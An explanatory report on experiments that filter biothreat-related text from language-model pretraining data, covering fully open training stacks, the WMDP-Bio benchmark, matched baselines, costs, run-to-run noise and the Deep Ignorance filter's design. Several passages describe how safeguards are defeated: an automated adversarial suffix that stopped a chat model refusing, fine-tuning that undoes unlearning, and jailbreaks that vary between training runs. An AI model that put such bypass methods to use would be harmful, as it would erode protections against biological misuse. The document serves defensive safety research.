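# Fully open training stacks and experiments on filtering biothreat knowledge from pretraining data

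## What is a pretraining data-filtering experiment, and what makes a training stack fully open?

A pretraining data-filtering experiment tests whether removing documents about a subject before training keeps a language model from acquiring knowledge of that subject. The experimenters train at least two models from scratch, one on a full collection of text and another on the same collection minus the chosen documents, and keep everything else about the training the same. The filter has worked if the filtered model does much worse on questions about the subject and about as well on everything else.

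The knowledge being filtered here is biology that could help someone make a weapon. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), which reports one filtering experiment, notes that in 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI both began, as a precaution, to treat new models as possibly able to help with biological or chemical weapons. Testing a filter against that risk is expensive because it requires pretraining, the costly part of making a model. It also requires control over materials that most developers keep private. A fully open training stack lets anyone download these materials. It includes the training data, the code and settings, and copies of the model saved during and after training, which together are enough to repeat the training or alter it.

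### How a language model is made

A language model is a large mathematical function that takes in text and gives a probability for each possible next token, which is a short word or part of a word. The function contains adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, and a small modern model has a few billion of them. They start out random. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model predicts each token in a huge body of text from the tokens before it. After every batch of text, the training program adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next tokens more probable. Each adjustment is called a training step. The model learns facts about viruses because they help it predict text about viruses, so removing that text might prevent it from learning them.

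*Instella* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes the whole training sequence for a three-billion-parameter model from the chip company AMD. Pretraining used about 4 trillion tokens of general text. A second stage, which developers call annealing or midtraining, used 58 billion tokens chosen for quality, with an emphasis on mathematics, code and reasoning. Developers concentrate specialised text in this stage, including scientific papers in some models, so a filter has to cover the annealing data too.

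Post-training then turns a predictor of text into an assistant. Liu and colleagues first trained their model on 2.3 million instructions paired with good responses. They then trained it on pairs of responses, one better than the other, to shift it towards the better kind. This second stage used 0.76 billion tokens, less than a five-thousandth of the pretraining text. Developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, throughout training. A researcher can use a checkpoint from the middle of training to examine what the model had learned by then, or resume training from that point with different data.

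### Refusal training, unlearning and filtering

Refusal training is the usual safeguard against misuse. During post-training, the developer trains the model on dangerous requests paired with refusals until it refuses such requests by itself. The knowledge stays in the weights, and people keep finding prompts, known as jailbreaks, that draw it out. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) gave a small demonstration in *The WMDP Benchmark* with Yi-34B, an open-weight chat model that had refused a question about pathogens. In fewer than 50 steps, an automated search found a nonsense string that stopped the model from refusing when appended to the question.

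Unlearning goes after the knowledge itself, though still after pretraining. The method that Li and colleagues proposed, CUT, trains a finished model on two goals at once. On text about the dangerous subject, it pushes the model's activations (the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to an answer) in the direction they take when a prompt casts the model as a novice. On harmless text, it penalises any change in the activations. The quantity to minimise is

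L = L_forget + α × L_retain,

where α sets how much weight the harmless text gets. They applied CUT to Zephyr-7B, a model with seven billion parameters, and its accuracy on a four-option test of weapons-related biology fell from 65.5% to 29.3%. Guessing gives 25%. On MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, the score slipped only from 58.5% to 57.0%. Ordinary virology suffered badly, however: accuracy on MMLU's virology questions dropped from 52.4% to 22.9%. Against the nonsense-string attack unlearning did much better than refusal training had, and an unlearned Yi-34B still produced gibberish after 2,500 steps.

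All of this assumes that the attacker can only send prompts. Once a developer publishes the weights, anyone can train the model further, which is called fine-tuning, and nobody can recall the copies. Li and colleagues tested their own unlearning method this way. They applied it to a seven-billion-parameter model, fine-tuned the model on cybersecurity text, and found that its accuracy on cybersecurity questions came back. They did not repeat the test for biology. O'Brien and colleagues reviewed the work up to 2025 and concluded that attackers could consistently undo the existing safeguards within several hundred fine-tuning steps, often fewer. Fine-tuning for an innocent purpose can also strip a safeguard by accident. One explanation, which O'Brien and colleagues take from earlier work by Jain and colleagues, is that fine-tuning mostly adds a thin "wrapper" over abilities that remain underneath,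 and a little more training removes the wrapper.

Data filtering should keep a model from learning dangerous knowledge, so that there is none to recover later. EleutherAI, the non-profit laboratory that ran the *Deep Ignorance* experiment with the UK AI Security Institute, argues in a blog post that a model that does not know how to make a bomb is unlikely to help with one, even if it never refuses.

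Li and colleagues objected in 2024 that users can put the missing knowledge back by fine-tuning. EleutherAI accepts this and does not expect a filtered model to withstand unlimited good data. It claims only that filtered knowledge is harder to restore than suppressed knowledge. Reviving a suppressed ability takes little text, sometimes none on the subject, while teaching a subject from nothing takes a collection of relevant documents and more computing time. Tamper resistance is the amount of further training an outsider needs before the safeguard stops working. It has to be measured because it could be a hundred steps or a million, and cannot be estimated from this reasoning alone.

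A crude filter removes useful biology along with the dangerous material. Researchers also can't apply a pretraining filter to a finished model, so they have to pretrain again to test a new one, whereas they can try a new unlearning method on a model they download.

The experimenters have to train at least two models, because the filtered model needs a matched baseline, a model trained identically on unfiltered data. Suppose a filtered model scores 30% on the biology test and another company's unfiltered model scores 50%. The two probably differ in size, architecture and amount of text, among other things, so we can learn little about the filter from the gap. With a matched baseline, the data are the only difference, and EleutherAI bases its causal claims on this. Filtering also shortens the collection, so the experimenters must make up the missing tokens by adding other documents or repeating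 some of those that remain. Otherwise, the filtered model will have had less training.

### WMDP-Bio and biothreat proxy knowledge

Researchers also need to measure what a model knows about biological weapons without publishing what a weapon-maker needs to know. They do this by testing biothreat proxy knowledge, which is biology related to weapons risk but safe enough to study openly. The standard test is WMDP-Bio, the biology part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark. Li and colleagues built the benchmark for more than $200,000 with academics and technical consultants from the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and several universities.

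WMDP-Bio's developers sorted knowledge into three bands. Green is general biology, which a model should keep. Red is hazardous material, and yellow is knowledge that leads to that material, is closely related to it or forms part of it. The WMDP-Bio questions come from the yellow band and cover topics such as the history of bioweapons programmes, virology with both peaceful and hostile uses, and the engineered viruses used in gene therapy. At least two experts from different organisations checked each four-option question. Two further specialists judged whether each biology question gave away anything sensitive, and lawyers reviewed the set against US export controls. The first version had 1,520 biology questions out of 4,157. The version now in use is smaller, and *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest* (2026) counts 1,273 out of 3,668.

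Li and colleagues had some evidence that the yellow band stands in for the red one. They had removed 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish, and they used these as a private test. Two models scored about the same on the private questions as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning. This is encouraging, but it covers only two models and one unlearning method, and outsiders cannot repeat the test because the questions are secret.

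The test comes with two collections of scientific papers from the PubMed database. The "forget" collection contains papers that the question writers drew on, and the "retain" collection contains papers on general biology, excluding the sensitive topics. EleutherAI reports roughly 20,000 forget papers and 60,000 retain papers. The names come from unlearning, which aims to remove the knowledge in the first collection from a model while preserving the knowledge in the second. Researchers can use the same labels to train an automatic filter for pretraining data. They can also attack a filtered model by fine-tuning it on the forget papers to see how quickly it picks up the knowledge.

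Deleting only the forget papers would probably not be enough. *SHRED* (2026), a paper on unlearning, searched the forget papers for longer words from each correct WMDP-Bio answer and found at least one for 92.9% of the questions. Many of these matches proved coincidental on inspection, and a substantial share of the questions depended on knowledge from elsewhere. The facts are also in textbooks, encyclopaedias and web pages, so a useful filter has to recognise the subject wherever it appears in hundreds of millions of documents.

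O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest option gets 46% of WMDP-Bio right, so a model can beat chance by a wide margin without any knowledge of biology. A low score is therefore more informative than a high one. Li and colleagues argue that a model that fails the test probably lacks knowledge a weapon-maker would want, but one that passes may still be unable to combine the facts into a working sequence of steps.

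### Grades of openness

How much of this work an outsider can do depends on what the developer has released. Anthropic lets the public send text to its model, Claude, and receive text back, but does not release the weights, data or training code. Meta's Llama is an open-weight model, so anyone can download the final weights and then fine-tune the model, apply unlearning to it or attack it. But Meta has not released the training data, so outsiders cannot remove documents from the data and train the model again. OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI, is fully open. Liu and colleagues use that label for models released with their weights, data recipes, processing scripts and training code. In filtering research, a fully open stack also includes the intermediate checkpoints.

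"Open source AI" is a less reliable label, because the bodies that define it disagree about data. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published an AI version in October 2024. It requires developers to release the parameters, the complete training code, and "data information" detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. It does not always require the dataset, and it mentions intermediate checkpoints only as an example of what a release might include. In its *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*, the Initiative says developers must share data they can lawfully pass on, but may withhold the rest if they describe it. It argues that open source AI could otherwise hardly exist in fields like medicine, where privacy law forbids sharing patients' records. OLMo and EleutherAI's Pythia models passed the Initiative's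 trial of the definition, but Llama 2 did not.

The Free Software Foundation takes the stricter view that training data should be free, so that users can retrain a model from scratch as well as adjust it. A year after the Initiative's definition appeared, FOSS Force's *Avoid OSAID* (2025) found that two prominent critics, Amanda Brock and Bruce Perens, were still unpersuaded. The lack of an open-data requirement had been among the main complaints from the start. The Linux Foundation's framework grades systems in three tiers instead of giving a single yes or no, according to the Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Open Source Artificial Intelligence Definition 1.0* (2025). The EU's AI Act requires less openness about data than any of these. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a developer can qualify for the Act's open-source exemptions with a free licence and public weights, architecture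 and usage information. The developer must still publish a summary of the training content, but not the content itself.

This disagreement matters in practice for filtering experiments, because a filter has to run on the documents themselves, and even a thorough description can't replace them. A model can meet the Initiative's definition even when some of its training text is unavailable to researchers.

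### Training compute, and two questions

Regulators sort models by a different measure, the amount of computation that went into training. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as a single addition or multiplication. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) leave developers free to choose how they estimate it. One option is to work from the number of chips and how long they ran. Another, for some large language models, is a simple approximation:

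C ≈ 6 × P × D,

where C is the compute in FLOP, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The six comes from about two operations per parameter to process each token and about four more to work out how the weights should change. The models in the Deep Ignorance experiment have 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens, so each took about 6 × (6.9 × 10⁹) × (5.5 × 10¹¹) ≈ 2.3 × 10²² FLOP. The rule holds for "dense" models, in which every parameter takes part in processing every token. The Commission accepts estimates within 30%.

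Under the same guidelines, a model that can generate language normally counts as "general-purpose" if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP, and whoever places it on the European market then has legal duties. The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk, and its developer must also assess and reduce that risk and protect the model against theft.

Two questions remain about this research. The first is whether it needs a fully open stack, since a company could run the same experiment on private data and an outsider might learn something from an open-weight model. Some companies say they filter for safety, but when EleutherAI surveyed the field in 2025, it found none that had described its method, reported how much text it removed, or measured the effect. The second question is whether rules aimed at the weights of frontier models, the most capable models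 of their time, would also affect small research models like these. Such rules might limit who can publish or download weights, and outsiders need a copy of a filtered model to test its tamper resistance.

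## What do open data, code and checkpoints each contribute?

To say that filtering made a model ignorant is to compare it with a model that would have existed if the researchers had left the data alone. The matched baseline stands in for that other model. In symbols, let Y(D, S, r) be a model's score on the biology test, where D is the training data, S is the architecture, code and settings, and r is whatever training leaves to chance. The effect of the filter is then

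effect = Y(D_full, S, r) − Y(D_filtered, S, r).

The two terms differ only in the training data, D. Public data let an outsider construct D_filtered, and public code and settings help keep the training setup, S, the same. Checkpoints mainly reduce the compute needed. Even with everything public, nobody can hold the randomness in training, r, completely fixed, so a single pair of models gives only limited evidence of filtering's effect.

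### Comparing unrelated models

The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives WMDP-Bio scores for four released models. Llama 4 Maverick scored 86.4%, gpt-oss-120b 86.3%, Qwen3-Coder 83.2%, and CWM, the coding model under assessment, 78.1%. These scores alone can't show whether CWM's developers kept some biology out of its training text. The models are unrelated, so S and r differ along with D, and any of the three could account for the gap of about eight points between CWM and the top two models. Refusals can also lower a score, and gpt-oss-120b declined to answer 0.6% of the biology questions.

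For *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained a large set of their own models because off-the-shelf ones differ in data, modelling decisions and optimiser (the rule that turns prediction errors into weight changes) all at once.

A filtered model is also hard to interpret without an unfiltered baseline. Evo 2's developers excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus, including plants and animals) from the training data of this DNA sequence model. Other researchers later fine-tuned it on the excluded genomes and improved some of its dual-use abilities (those with both peaceful and harmful uses). As *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) points out, nobody knows how Evo 2 would have performed without the filter. An unfiltered Evo 2 might have been nearly as weak at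 these tasks and gained as much from the fine-tuning.

### Data

*OLMo* (2024), the paper on the first OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), complained that developers often released weights without the pretraining data, and that their documentation was often too thin to reproduce the work. Ai2 published its own pretraining dataset, Dolma, which has trillions of tokens in billions of documents, and WIMBD, a tool for analysing it.

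Access to the training documents lets researchers count what appears in them as well as delete some of them. EleutherAI built Pythia, a suite of 16 models with between 70 million and 12 billion parameters, for this kind of research. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) counted how often the people and things in each trivia question and its answer had appeared together in the text a model had trained on so far. In models with 2.8 billion parameters or more, accuracy began to correlate with these counts after about 65,000 training steps, 45% of the way through. The correlation was largely absent in smaller models. Biderman and colleagues suggest using such counts to predict whether a model of a given size will learn a given fact.

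Someone designing a biothreat filter could do the same before paying for any training, by counting how often the facts behind each test question still appear in the filtered text. The result for small models is a reason for caution, because a model that is too small may fail the test with or without a filter.

Biderman and colleagues also tested whether a passage's position in training affects how likely a model is to memorize it. They prompted models with 32 tokens from a training passage and checked whether the models reproduced the next 32 exactly. They had expected models to memorize later passages more often, but position made little difference. So a developer can't rely on a model to forget unwanted passages by placing them at the start of training. The test covered only word-for-word memory, and knowledge of a subject could behave differently, but the result gives no reason to think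 that reordering the data could replace filtering.

### Code and settings

Matching S means using the same architecture, tokeniser (the program that cuts text into tokens), batch size, learning rate (how far the weights move at each step) and many smaller choices in both runs. Developers usually lower the learning rate gradually on a schedule, and an outsider who assumed a standard schedule would match neither of two models described in *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025). The team planned the seven-billion-parameter model's schedule for 5 trillion tokens, then stretched its second half to reach 5.93 trillion. They planned the 32-billion-parameter model's schedule for 5.93 trillion tokens but stopped at 5.5 trillion.

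This matters less if the researchers train both models themselves. Any working code will do, as long as they use the same code and settings for both. The developer's exact settings matter more if the researchers save a run by using the developer's released model as their baseline. That seems feasible with Olmo 3. In *Reproducing Olmo 3 7B Pre-training in MaxText*, Amirkhanyan, Ran and colleagues (2026) repeated the seven-billion-parameter model's pretraining and midtraining at Google, using different software and chips. They worked from Ai2's data, code, configurations, checkpoints and logs, and their model matched the original on both the training curve and held-out measures.

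Matched training runs also need to see the data in the same order. Deleting a document moves everything after it forward, so every later batch changes unless the code puts a replacement in the same place. Pythia includes a script that reconstructs the exact contents of every batch, which makes this substitution possible.

Biderman and colleagues trained each of Pythia's eight model sizes twice, once on the Pile, a public collection of English text, and once on a copy with near-duplicates removed. The shorter copy had only 207 billion tokens, so they went through it about one and a half times to reach the same 300 billion tokens of training. Removing the duplicates had no clear benefit, although other groups had reported one. Biderman and colleagues could attribute this result to the data with some confidence because they had kept the architectures and the amount of training the same.

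### Checkpoints

Biderman and colleagues saved 154 checkpoints of every Pythia model. One is from before training began, ten are from the first 512 steps, and the rest were saved every 1,000 steps, or roughly every 2.1 billion tokens. All the models in each half of the suite trained on the same text in the same order, so a researcher can work out exactly what any model had trained on by any checkpoint.

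Pythia used its checkpoints for an experiment on gender bias. The experiment restarted four of the models trained on deduplicated text, the largest with 6.9 billion parameters, from the point where 21 billion tokens (7% of training) remained. It restored the weights and the optimiser state (running averages from earlier steps), then repeated the rest of training on the same text in the same order, but with most masculine pronouns changed to feminine ones. It also restarted the 1.4-billion-parameter model from an earlier point, with 63 billion tokens (21%) remaining.

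Each original model served as the baseline for its altered copy. On WinoBias, a test of whether a model links pronouns to occupations in stereotyped ways, all the altered copies chose the stereotyped pronoun less often, and the largest went from favouring stereotypes to favouring their opposites. Bias also fell on a second test, CrowS-Pairs, but the results were noisy, and Biderman and colleagues could not tell whether the noise came from the models or the test. The models' general ability to predict text barely changed. Biderman and colleagues argued that models from two different collections would have differed in many other ways, and that even the order of the data might affect bias.

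Repeating the last 7% of a training run from a checkpoint takes much less compute than starting again. For the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the repeated part took about 8.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP, against 1.2 × 10²² for the whole run. These figures use the approximation C ≈ 6 × P × D, where C is compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens.

Branching from a late checkpoint is less useful for studying filtering. The new pronouns contradicted what the model had learned, whereas a filter only withholds text. A model that has trained on 93% of an unfiltered collection has probably already learned most of what it will learn about viruses, whatever researchers remove from the remaining 7%. Late branching is better suited to questions about the annealing stage. For example, researchers could start from a filtered model and test whether unfiltered annealing data teach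 it about viruses.

Checkpoints also help people who can't afford to pretrain anything. They can download a filtered model and its baseline, then give both a new biology test or fine-tune both to compare how quickly they learn the subject. If the developers published intermediate checkpoints, they can also see when in training the two models began to diverge.

### Which parts are indispensable?

To run a filtering experiment, researchers need usable data to filter and working training code, though the code doesn't have to be the original developer's. Existing checkpoints mostly save money, since researchers who lack them can still train both models, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data, from scratch. People who only want to check somebody else's experiment need the final checkpoints of both models most.

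*How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) sorts research questions by how much access each one requires. A closed model is enough to show that something is possible, because a single success proves it. In practice, evaluating a model or comparing it with others requires the weights, partly because companies change closed models over time. On one test of recognising prime numbers, the performance of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 changed by as much as 60% between their March and June 2023 versions.

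Closed products also put hidden instructions and filters around the model. If a closed chatbot doesn't answer a question about a pathogen, an outsider can't tell whether the model lacks the knowledge or a separate program blocked the answer.

For questions about the effect of training data, Michaelov and colleagues say that researchers often need some combination of data, checkpoints and gradients, which are the numbers that tell the training program how to change each weight. They name Pythia, OLMo and Hugging Face's SmolLM as the most open models available. (One of them works at EleutherAI, which made Pythia.)

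The paper's summary table is more lenient than its text. The table lists open weights as sufficient for "behavioral" interpretability, even though the paper defines interpretability broadly enough to include tracing a behaviour back to the training data. For a claim about filtering, the text's stricter standard seems closer to right. Even that standard may be too weak, since testing the claim requires training a model on altered data, and being able to read the data is not enough for that.

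### What Olmo 3 makes possible

Ai2 has published data and code along with its models for several generations. In *2 OLMo 2 Furious*, Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues (2025) released OLMo 2's weights, full training data, code, logs and thousands of intermediate checkpoints. Olmo 3 came out on 20 November 2025 in versions with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, and Ai2 updated it to Olmo 3.1 on 12 December, according to its *Olmo 3* announcement. The Olmo 3 base models are trained in three stages, the last of which teaches them to handle long documents. Ettinger and colleagues released every intermediate checkpoint, the mix of text used in each stage and the larger pool from which they drew it.

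| Stage | Tokens in training | Tokens in the released pool | A filtering experiment it allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Up to 5.9 trillion | 9 trillion | Train a filtered model from scratch |
| Midtraining | 100 billion | 2 trillion | Filter only the specialised text, starting from a released checkpoint |
| Long-context extension | 50 billion (7B model) or 100 billion (32B model) | 640 billion | Test whether long scientific papers bring filtered knowledge back |

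The data for the later instruction and reasoning training are public too, so a researcher could carry the filter through to the finished assistant.

Counting documents requires both the pool and the mix, because Ettinger and colleagues repeated text from sources they considered valuable. FineMath, a set of mathematical web pages, has 34 billion tokens in the pool and 152 billion in the mix, so a count based on the pool would understate the model's exposure to it more than fourfold. The published mixes are reconstructions of what the training program sampled, and they cover all the tokens the models trained on.

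Much of the relevant biology is probably in the academic PDFs, which make up 805 billion tokens of the pretraining mix, or 13.6%. Web pages account for another 76%. Ai2 sorted both into 24 topics, but a category like "Science and Technology" is too broad to use as a biothreat filter. The long-context stage draws on the same PDFs, including 22.3 million documents of more than 8,000 tokens each. If researchers filtered only the pretraining mix, some of the removed papers could return in this final stage.

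Ettinger and colleagues put the cost of the 32-billion-parameter model at $2.75 million, for about 56 days on 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips at $2 per chip-hour. By their figures, the main pretraining stage took roughly 980,000 chip-hours, or nearly $2 million. They ran midtraining twice in parallel, which took about a day and a half including evaluation and comes to around $74,000 for both runs. An experimenter could do the same with filtered text in one run and unfiltered text in the other.

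The reported training speed for the smaller model is 7,700 tokens per second on each chip. At the same price, and with no crashes, training it on the full pretraining mix would cost about $430,000. Training it on 550 billion tokens, the amount used in *Deep Ignorance*, would cost about $40,000. Ai2 also published a sample mix of about 150 billion tokens for people with less computing power, which would cost about $11,000 to train on.

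The cheapest option might not work for this purpose, because a baseline trained on far fewer than 550 billion tokens might know so little biology that a filter would have nothing to remove. O'Brien and colleagues, whose models have the same architecture as Pythia's 6.9-billion-parameter model, kept training until they passed 50% on WMDP-Bio, which took all 550 billion tokens.

These prices cover only the final runs. Ai2's *Open by design* (2026) estimates that exploratory work takes up 82% of a training effort in some cases. A team that adopts a published recipe can skip much of that work.

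Nobody appears to have published a biothreat filtering experiment on OLMo as of early December 2026. Magnusson and colleagues used the most similar method when they trained models on versions of Dolma without code or without Reddit text, but they were studying how to choose good training data, not how to keep knowledge out of a model.

### OLMo in late 2026

Ai2 lost much of the Olmo team in 2026. In May, GeekWire's *Microsoft adds more former Ai2 researchers to its superintelligence team* counted at least ten people who had moved to Microsoft, including the core of the team. The chair of Ai2's board had said in March that it was "really hard to do extreme-scale model work inside of a nonprofit". Ai2's main funder had also switched from giving it an overall annual budget to funding individual proposals. Nathan Lambert, who worked on Olmo's post-training, also left, and wrote in Interconnects'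 *Farewell Ai2* that fully open post-training recipes were about as far behind as they had ever been. That gap matters less here because a filtering experiment depends more on pretraining recipes.

Ai2 has continued to work on Olmo. In May, it switched on a new computing cluster, part of a $152 million programme paid for by Nvidia and the US National Science Foundation. The research lead of the Olmo team listed larger-scale pretraining among its plans. In October, Ai2 released new training code, which *Introducing Olmo-core 3* (Wiggers, 2026) describes as one of the core systems behind the next generation of Olmo.

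On 30 November Ai2 released Olmicro, a suite of five small models with between 275 million and 2.7 billion parameters. According to Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*, the aim was to bring Pythia's approach to a newer generation of models, because Pythia's largest model scores around chance on MMLU. That also makes the original Pythia models a poor choice for filtering research, because filtering can't measurably lower a score that is already around chance.

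Olmicro comes with its training data, code and 1,707 intermediate checkpoints. The smallest model takes about a day to pretrain on one machine with eight chips, and the largest takes about a week on 16 such machines. In a companion post, Ai2 suggests that researchers branch from a checkpoint to try a different recipe or compare design choices under matched conditions. Testing data filtering would be an obvious use, but researchers would first have to check that a model with 2.7 billion parameters can do well on WMDP-Bio.

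### Run-to-run variation

Two runs with the same data, code and settings still produce different models if they use different seeds, the numbers that determine the starting weights and the order of the text. For their study of data choices, Magnusson and colleagues trained 1,050 models, using 25 versions of the training data, 14 sizes up to one billion parameters and three seeds for each combination. At the largest size, the standard deviation in scores between runs that differed only in their seed was as high as two percentage points for some versions of the data on most tests.

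Suppose that models in a filtering experiment vary by that much. If σ is the standard deviation of a single run, and the researchers train n_1 filtered and n_2 unfiltered models, the difference between the two average scores has a standard deviation of

√(σ²/n_1 + σ²/n_2).

With σ = 2 and one model of each kind, this comes to 2.8 points, so a three-point gap could easily be due to chance, and even a five-point gap would occasionally appear without a real effect. With three models of each kind, the figure falls to 1.6 points. A σ of 2 is at the high end of what Magnusson and colleagues found, but they used general tests and smaller models than those in *Deep Ignorance*, so the right value for WMDP-Bio could be higher or lower.

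Which jailbreaks work on a model can depend heavily on the individual training run. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) gave the DataDecide models the same safety training and compared which jailbreak prompts got past their refusals. The results correlated at 0.984 for two copies of the same pretraining run, 0.811 for separate runs on the same data, and 0.779 for runs on different data. Changing the data as well as the run therefore lowered the correlation only slightly more than changing the run alone.

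The data had more influence on how often a model gave in, but one model per dataset was still too few to compare datasets reliably. Two datasets came out in the wrong order in 23.4% of comparisons. The standard error of a dataset's average was 3.44 points with one model and 1.99 with three.

Chang and colleagues also repeated one pretraining run with its original seed. The new models were only slightly more like the original than models trained with a different seed, apparently because of tiny differences in how the chips did the arithmetic. So publishing the seed isn't enough to recreate the original model, and even a careful repeat of an Olmo 3 run will produce a different model from the range that the recipe allows.

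A study with one run per condition can still support a claim about a large effect. If a filtered model scores 20 points lower on WMDP-Bio than its baseline, random variation between runs is very unlikely to explain the gap. The claim that filtering did no harm elsewhere is weaker, because it rests on finding only a small difference. Random variation could hide a real two-point loss in general ability or produce an apparent gain. It also makes it hard to tell which of two filters is better when their scores are close. Training several models with different filters helps somewhat, because chance is unlikely to shift all their scores in the same direction. But if they share a single baseline, an unusual baseline would distort every comparison.

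Tamper resistance may also vary between runs. Chang and colleagues studied refusals rather than missing knowledge, which could well be more consistent, but a measurement on one filtered model strictly applies only to that run.

Branching two models from a shared checkpoint should reduce the noise, because they share most of their training, but some noise may remain. Chang and colleagues cite work by Lu and colleagues in which branches that differed only in the last 1% of their pretraining text refused differently after identical post-training.

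Repeating runs takes less compute with small models, and their results can still be informative. Magnusson and colleagues compared pairs of datasets using models of 150 million parameters, and the dataset that did better at that size also did better at a billion parameters about 80% of the time. But that was on general tests, and models this small may learn too little about pathogens to be useful in a biothreat experiment. At seven billion parameters, a project by Madaan and colleagues, cited by Chang and colleagues, trained ten models that differed only in their starting weights, using about 15,000 chip-hours each. Training a filtered model and its baseline three times each would therefore take about 90,000 chip-hours, compared with 30,000 for a single pair.

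## How was the Deep Ignorance experiment built?

For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues trained a baseline model with 6.9 billion parameters on public text, and trained matching models on filtered copies of the same text. The filtered models learned much less biothreat proxy knowledge than the baseline and did about as well on most other tests. EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford took part in the work. The paper first appeared in August 2025, and the machine-learning conference ICLR published the final version in 2026.

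Most of the ingredients were already public:

| Step | What the team used | What was open |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword blocklist | The labelled papers that accompany WMDP-Bio | Data, on application |
| Classifier | ModernBERT-Large, a small text model | Weights |
| Pretraining | DCLM, a collection of web pages | Data |
| Annealing | A mix modelled on OLMo 2's | Data and recipe |
| Model design | Pythia's 6.9-billion-parameter architecture | Design |
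| Training program | GPT-NeoX, EleutherAI's training library | Code |
| Testing | WMDP-Bio, MMLU and three other tests | Questions and testing code |

### The blocklist

The filter has up to two stages. The first flags documents using a list of keywords, which takes little compute. In the optional second stage, a small neural network scores the flagged documents, and its scores determine which ones to remove.

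The blocklist came from two labelled collections released with WMDP-Bio, one of 24,453 forget papers and one of 66,360 retain papers. O'Brien and colleagues reserved some of the papers for tuning and testing the filter and built the list from 15,231 forget papers. They used Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight language model, to extract technical terms that rarely occur in ordinary writing, then to check whether each term on its own was relevant to biological risk.

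Many of those terms appear throughout biology. To remove the most common ones, the team kept a term only if at least 40% of its occurrences in the labelled papers were in forget papers. They chose 40% by trying several values on the papers reserved for tuning. The remaining 6,178 terms include names of microbes and their parts, cell types, laboratory materials and techniques, and a lot of immunology vocabulary. Many of them could also appear in a paper about vaccines or cancer.

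The blocklist flags any document that contains two or more of its terms. This takes only a text search, which ordinary processors can do in parallel, so the team could run it on the entire collection. It flagged about 34.5 million of the roughly 410 million pretraining documents (8.42%) and about 8.3 million of the 89 million annealing documents (9.36%).

### Precision and recall

A filter can go wrong by removing harmless documents or by missing relevant ones. Precision measures the first kind of error and recall the second:

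precision = relevant documents flagged ÷ all documents flagged

recall = relevant documents flagged ÷ all relevant documents

The blocklist had a recall of 98.0% and a precision of 58.3% on the labelled papers reserved for testing and rewritten versions of them. It caught nearly all the relevant documents, but about four in ten of those it flagged were harmless. The team deliberately favoured recall over precision because a relevant document that gets through may teach the model something, while losing a harmless one usually matters little.

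In a second test, O'Brien and colleagues added about 7,700 web documents that the blocklist had already flagged, and precision fell to 44.0%. Some fall was inevitable because every harmless document among them counted as an error.

The team had Llama 3.3 label about 75,000 flagged web documents. It put about 8,500 of them, or 11%, in the proxy category, even though the team told it to include borderline cases. If that share holds for the whole collection, about 30 million of the 34.5 million flagged pretraining documents were harmless.

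Recall on web text is harder to judge because the test excluded relevant web pages with fewer than two blocklisted terms. The 98% figure therefore applies to scientific papers and rewrites of them. O'Brien and colleagues did not measure how often the filter wrongly removed or wrongly kept documents in a random sample of the training data, because labelling enough of them would have taken a lot of work. They infer from the filtered models' low scores on WMDP-Bio that recall was high enough.

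That is reasonable for this test, but the filter had an advantage because its keywords came from the same collection of papers that the question writers used. It was therefore searching for vocabulary likely to appear in the test. A developer filtering for truly dangerous knowledge would need labelled examples of that knowledge, and might not know as precisely which topics to cover.

### The classifier

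The second stage is meant to keep harmless documents that the blocklist flagged. It uses ModernBERT-Large, a small open-weight model that processes text but doesn't generate it. The team trained it further on 198,184 labelled documents to score documents between 0 and 1, with higher scores for text that looks more like proxy knowledge.

Nearly all the expert labels were on scientific papers, and a classifier trained only on those might not recognise the same facts in a lecture or an exam. The team therefore had a language model rewrite each forget paper as a lecture transcript, an exam and an article, and did the same with a sample of the general biology papers. They kept all versions of a paper in the same data split, so that the classifier was never trained on one version and tested on another. They also added the web documents that Llama 3.3 had labelled, and papers on cybersecurity, economics,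 physics and other subjects as further harmless examples.

ModernBERT can process up to 8,192 tokens at once, so the team split longer documents into chunks and removed the whole document if any chunk scored above a threshold. They set this threshold at 0.0105 for most of their filters, a very cautious value that removed about 5% of the annealing documents. They also tried a threshold of 0.5.

The paper prints a few randomly chosen documents that the cautious version removed from the annealing data. Some are about hepatitis or antibiotics. Others include a news story about oil prices during the pandemic, an encyclopaedia entry on a college basketball tournament that COVID-19 had cut short, a programmer's question about making software harder to copy, and a set of French translation exercises, one of which mentioned drought monitoring. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that translations confused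 the classifier because its training documents were all in English. They don't report the classifier's precision or recall, but they conclude from samples like these that false positives were probably common.

The two stages can be combined in different ways for pretraining and annealing. These are the three main settings:

| Filter | Pretraining documents removed | Annealing documents removed |
|---|---|---|
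| Strong | 8.42% (blocklist alone) | 9.36% (blocklist alone) |
| Weak | 8.42% (blocklist alone) | 4.96% (blocklist, then classifier at 0.0105) |
| Extra weak | 0.94% (blocklist, then classifier at 0.5) | 2.02% (blocklist, then classifier at 0.5) |

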